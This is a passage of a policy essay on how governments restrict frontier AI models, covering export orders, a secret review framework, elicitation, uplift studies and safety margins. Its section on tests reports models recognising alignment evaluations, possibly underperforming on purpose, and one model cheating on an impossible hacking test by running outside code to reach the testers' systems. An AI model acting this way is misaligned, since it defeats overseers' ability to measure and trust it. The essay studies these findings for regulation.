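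Lastly, officials no longer trusted Anthropic. They had told the company that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order, according to Fox Business, and they thought it had dismissed their concerns. A developer's attitude matters when the danger depends on safeguards, because the developer has to keep repairing them. But an official's impression of a few tense phone calls is a poor basis for a worldwide restriction, especially when Anthropic's participants remember the calls differently.

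The two sides also disagree about how serious the weakness is, which is easier to assess. On the public record it looks minor, though officials may know things they cannot publish. Anthropic tested other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that they could produce the same results Amazon got from Fable. It also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but it makes a specific claim and names the models. Neither Amazon nor the government has published comparable evidence that the weakness is more serious.

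The critics' strongest complaint is that nobody published any criteria. R Street objects that the department acted on a third party's claim without giving notice, and that a later administration could use the same power against any company it disliked. The suspicion of favouritism has some basis. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

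Critics also ask why the government left similar models alone, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The answer depends on whether the order was about the underlying model's hacking skill or about what people could get past Fable's safeguards. If it was about hacking skill, the government could reasonably single out Mythos and Fable, because Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at hacking than any other model. But it is hard to see why the controls ended on 30 June, when the model was as skilled as before. If the order was about Fable's safeguards, its end makes sense, since Anthropic had added a filter. But GPT-5.5 could do the same things without anyone having to get past a safeguard, so the government should have been at least as worried about it.

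R Street adds that the order would have been easy to evade even if Anthropic could have checked nationalities. An American could send Fable a question and forward the answer to a friend abroad. Export officials can inspect a warehouse or trace a machine by its serial number, but they have no equivalent check for an online service.

Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would consider how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A technique that let a beginner do only what a free model already does would score low on added ability, however easy it was to use. If the scale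 had existed in June, Lutnick could have cited it. It would be more credible if people outside the companies did the scoring.

### The August framework and the dispute over licensing

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. Unlike the benchmark, the framework is not classified under the order, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with these and other large companies, including Meta and Nvidia, and that those present agreed to it.

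Public information about the framework comes mostly from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either of those criteria. It's also unclear how this definition relates to the NSA's classified threshold. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

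The framework excludes open models. Controls would achieve little after an open model's release, which is a reason to examine it beforehand, when the developer can still decide not to release it. A closed model with a dangerous flaw, by contrast, can go offline within hours, as Fable did. The exclusion also does nothing about equally capable Chinese models with weaker safeguards, which Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute raised with Reuters as an unanswered question.

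The secrecy may hurt smaller companies most. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the document, and that most open-source developers had not seen it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

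Whether these actions amount to licensing depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what the government did to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the order as a disguised system of advance approval.

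An article on Just Security makes the opposing argument that the president could not lawfully have used this order to create mandatory licensing, because the order does not invoke a statute that would allow it. The article predicts that the courts would soon stop any attempt. This is probably correct about a formal licensing requirement, and OpenAI would not have broken the order by ignoring the request. But a company that agrees to a request has little reason to sue, so the courts may never review informal licensing.

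The critics are right about the practical effect in June, though two cases are weak evidence of a lasting system. The pressure came more from the export letter than from the executive order. Without the threat of another letter, a developer could decline a review and lose little except the government's goodwill.

An informal system has fewer protections than a formal one. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly letting one party's national committee try a new model before an election while withholding it from the other party's. The Center wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule a restriction.

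### A level of capability and two product names

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Commerce letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| What does the label cover? | Models above a level of hacking skill, reportedly only closed ones | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| By what test? | A classified benchmark and threshold | No published test; officials cited a weakness in Fable's safeguards |
| Who decides? | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | The Commerce Secretary |
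| What follows? | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to partners | A licence for any foreign person's access, with criminal and civil penalties |
| How does it come off? | No published procedure | The Secretary withdraws the requirement, and can reimpose it |

The order's label can cover a competitor's model, or a new version of Mythos, once the NSA has tested it. If Anthropic had trained a better model in June and given it a new name, the letter would not have covered it. That may be why Lutnick asked for commitments about future models before lifting the restriction.

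The order is mainly about hazard rather than risk. The letter is harder to classify because it restricted the models as if they were hazardous in themselves, but Lutnick withdrew it after Anthropic had reduced the risk with a better filter and promises to cooperate. Unlike an explosives maker that repackages a product after a failed test, Anthropic did not know in advance which test it had to pass.

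The order's text does not specify whether the NSA should test a model with or without its safeguards. This could decide the result for Fable, which might fall below the threshold with its filters on. A developer trying to keep its next model out of the category would need to know which test applies before deciding whether to spend money on better filters or on training the hacking skill out of the model.

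## Whether a capability is stable and measurable enough to carry a legal label

Even if the NSA published its hacking benchmark, a model's score would be a weaker basis for a legal label than a laboratory's finding that a powder explodes. Danger lists for physical things work because the danger lasts, competent testers agree about it, and officials can count and hold the thing. These assumptions hold much less well for AI capabilities, and they don't always hold even for physical things. New packaging can change an explosive's UN classification, and a weakened pathogen can regain its strength.

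### What people can get out of a released model

The weights of a released model stay the same until someone retrains them, and every copy works as well as the original. But people can improve the model's performance without changing its weights by giving it better instructions, more computing time for each attempt, or a *scaffold*, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Testers call this *elicitation*.

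The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of computing time by giving models a set of narrow hacking tasks with different limits on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A tester who set a lower limit would have recorded these tasks as failures. On public software-engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

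AISI also built two simulated networks and used them to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. A model had to complete 32 steps to attack a company's systems or seven to attack an industrial control system. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. A government that tested with 10 million tokens could therefore place a model below a threshold that it could cross if a criminal let it use more tokens.

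Rescorla explains that adding tools also makes an agent more capable, usually without retraining the model, because each tool comes with a description. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, cite work by METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than differences between model versions. They conclude that a claim about a model's capability that doesn't specify how testers elicited it is a claim about only one test configuration.

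Further training changes the weights themselves and costs far less than initial training, which Rescorla puts at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The differences between the Claude Sonnet versions in Kaplan's post suggest how much later training can add. Developers do not always explain how they allow for such gains. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework only 25% on this point, although they praised it for considering that automated AI research might produce unexpected improvements.

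A legal test would therefore have to specify the tools and computing budget as well as the model. Jackson and colleagues similarly prefer to assess the whole system, including tools and interfaces. Fixing the configuration would make the result more stable. But an attacker doesn't have to use it, so testers should use at least as many resources as a likely attacker would have.

Raising the success rate by using more tokens soon becomes expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added five points, raising the rate from 50% to 65% would take eight times as many tokens, and reaching 80% would take 64 times as many. The cost also limits criminals, though it would matter less to a foreign intelligence agency.

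### How soon other models catch up

A label on one model also becomes less useful as other models reach the same level. In AISI's simulated company network, the average number of attack steps models completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, have historically trailed the leading closed models by about six months to a year. The recent GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 are already competitive with the leading closed models on some tasks.

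If this gap persists, restricting a closed model gives defenders a useful period, perhaps six to twelve months, to repair flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model. After that, a label without an expiry date could still restrict a closed model that has filters and monitoring, while an equally capable one is available without either. American encryption controls became hard to justify for a similar reason.

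### Two studies of novices

For biological weapons, companies' thresholds depend largely on uplift, so testers need to study people as well as models. In two studies published in February 2026, researchers gave novices similar AI models from 2025 and got very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the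 other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants in both groups found YouTube the most helpful resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used computer-based problems instead, testing 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked in only one condition. AI made the odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

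The studies are compatible, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. Results also depend on how well people use AI, a problem that does not arise when a laboratory tests dynamite. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a group with more practice might have shown more uplift from the same models.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the better guide to whether a novice could physically make something, but its main result is imprecise because only nine people completed the core tasks. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. When they later pooled the results for all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though they could not exclude a small negative effect.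 A regulator should not treat the trial as proof that the models gave no uplift, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

### A rule for deciding when uplift is too large

Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights have proposed a rule for deciding when a model exceeds a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The rule specifies who counts as a non-expert, which kinds of attack the test must cover, and how much a model must help. The researchers tried it on a model before its release, with 527 non-experts who wrote plans for fictional attacks but did not carry them out.

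One group wrote a plan using only internet search, then revised it the next day with the model. A second group had only internet search, and a third had the model from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two showed how much the model helped people write a new plan. Comparing the first group's original and revised plans showed how much it helped them improve an existing one. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, among other things, without knowing which plans involved the model.

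Under the main criterion, the model must improve at least one of these scores, and the improvement must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on an estimated probability. The improvement must appear in both comparisons. Additional criteria concern the quality and reliability of the model's instructions.

The model gave enough expert-level instruction to meet one of the additional criteria for all four kinds of weapon, but met the main criterion only for radiological weapons. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest.

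The rule's main advantage is that it sets numbers before the test, which ATF failed to do for rocket fuel. But the 10% requirement can miss a large relative increase in a small risk. A model that raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 8% would make them eight times as likely without meeting the requirement on that measure. Requiring an effect in both comparisons is also demanding. Participants who revised their chemical plans with the model improved the operational parts, but not enough to exceed the threshold.

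A bigger problem is that a model can pass because the study was too small to detect uplift. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead required stricter safeguards when the company could not rule out a dangerous capability. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any uplift is *below* 10% of the scale. A small, imprecise study would then count against the developer. Gupta and colleagues expect the numbers to need recalibration as models improve, so a legislator should probably leave them to regulations that officials can update.

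### Tests that the model recognises

Other details of a test can change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) finds that changing the format of the questions can raise a model's safety score on one benchmark and lower it on another, and that scoring rules can create or reverse a finding. Two careful testers could therefore disagree about the same model.

Newer models also often suspect that they are being tested. In tests by AISI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by following rules when it could get away with breaking them. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also covers the finding.

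*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between a model considering that it might be in a test and behaving differently because of it. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

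The 96% figure is a serious problem for alignment tests, because good behaviour under suspected observation is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It matters less for capability tests, because a model that breaks into a well-protected test system has shown that it can do so, whatever it suspected. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might have held back. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but had no evidence by late 2025 that they did so unprompted. Developers still take the possibility seriously, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on it in its assessment of weapons capabilities.

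Test results are therefore better evidence for applying a label than for removing one, provided that testers check how the model succeeded, because some models cheat. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. A score obtained by cheating would overstate a model's skill at the intended task, although the cheating could reveal a different dangerous skill.

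Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In May 2026, AISI reported that the first Mythos model and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking tests. These tests could show that both models were very capable, but not how much further their abilities went. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers warned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure. A legislator who wanted two thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, would need tests hard enough to distinguish models that reach only the lower threshold from those that reach both.

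### Copying, remote access and recall

Storage and possession rules are written for dangerous things that somebody keeps in a particular place. Model weights are a file, so a law could make it an offence to possess them without a licence. But quantity limits like those for toxins would make little sense, because anyone with one copy of a model can make many more.

Deciding what counts as the same model is also difficult. A list could identify a file by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight would change the fingerprint and leave the capability intact. A broader rule could cover every modified version, including one whose developer had trained out the dangerous skill. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) add in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that people can very easily move models between countries, even those with different rules on training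 or using them.

Customers of a closed model do not possess the weights, so a storage rule would apply only to the company that runs the model, and a possession offence would not cover a criminal who rents access to it. But the company can keep a record of its customers and withdraw the model from all of them at once. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, it withdrew them faster than any dynamite manufacturer could recall its product. The company could also limit how many tokens an unvetted customer uses on a single hacking task, which AISI's results suggest would reduce what the customer could achieve.

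Filters make the classification of a closed model less certain. In December 2025 the UK government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time it needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. An authority that gives a closed model a milder label because of its filters would therefore have to keep testing them, and it should ignore filters when it classifies models with open weights.

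### The generality objection

Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation, even if officials can test them well. Programs that screen job applicants, borrowers or tenants raise similar concerns about fairness, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can do this screening, but it can also write children's stories and draft legal documents, which raise quite different concerns. These uses mainly share the technical properties of the model, such as its size and training compute. Wang and colleagues expect rules based on such properties to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

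They also think that such models are inherently harder to test. The tester of a tenant-screening program knows its purpose and inputs, and another tester can repeat the work. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, and its benchmark results may be a poor guide to how well it performs a real task after someone has adapted it.

Developers can also avoid rules about technology by changing their methods. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one way of altering DNA, so some seed producers used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations instead. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky. Kaplan warns of a similar problem with limits on pretraining.

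This objection is strong against compute thresholds but less convincing against a rule about one dangerous capability, because a rule on hacking does not have to deal with children's stories. Wang and colleagues would still regard a capability benchmark as a technical proxy for harm, and the laboratory trial supports their doubts in biology, where models with good benchmark scores gave little practical help. A good hacking test measures something closer to the harm than a biology quiz does, because the model can carry out the attack itself, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into real services in July 2026.

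Wang and colleagues generally prefer to regulate uses and their consequences, and to strengthen other barriers to misuse. They accept technical proxies as a last resort if three conditions hold: rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. An open-weight model that can attack power grids could meet the first two conditions, because a rule about use would do little to stop an anonymous attacker abroad. The third condition depends on the rule, and mandatory testing before publication would be much easier to justify than a permanent ban on a skill that defenders also need.

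### Margins, presumptions and review

The best reply to the measurement problem is that regulators rarely have exact measurements of danger and have developed ways to manage without them. One is to set the legal limit below the level at which they expect serious harm. Anthropic already leaves such margins. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a "wider safety margin" for Fable's hacking filters because the new model was better at hacking, even though the filters would block some harmless requests. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and it kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

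A regulator could base a safety margin on measurements like AISI's. Suppose that a score of 80 indicates a dangerous model, that official tests use 10 million tokens, and that attackers with ten times that budget can raise scores by up to 60%. The legal threshold should then be 50, since 50 × 1.6 = 80. A new scaffold could still raise scores by more than 60%, so the regulator would need to check the margin regularly.

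German arson law and the EU's compute threshold both use presumptions to deal with facts that are hard to prove. A legislator could also presume that a model above the threshold score has the dangerous capability unless its developer shows otherwise. But no developer can prove that nobody will ever find a better way to use its model, so the presumption would be almost impossible to rebut unless the law specified what evidence is enough. For example, it could be enough that independent testers failed to reach the dangerous level with specified tools and a specified budget.

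Regular review can correct an outdated label, but the two-year cycle for the pathogen list would be too slow. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, this length doubled every 67 to 91 days in tests with 2.5 million tokens, but every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. If it doubled every 45 days, it would grow 16-fold in six months. It would make more sense to review a label whenever someone publishes a much better scaffold or an equally capable open-weight model. Jackson and colleagues want institutions that can keep risk models up to date, and an agency would need its own technical staff and computing power to do this.

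These methods work best when officials can correct their mistakes, which they cannot do once a model's weights are public. That is a good reason to require a wider margin before publication. The evidence needed also depends on the consequences of the label. An uncertain test result can justify more testing or better security, but a court should want much firmer evidence of what a model can do before imprisoning someone for possessing it.
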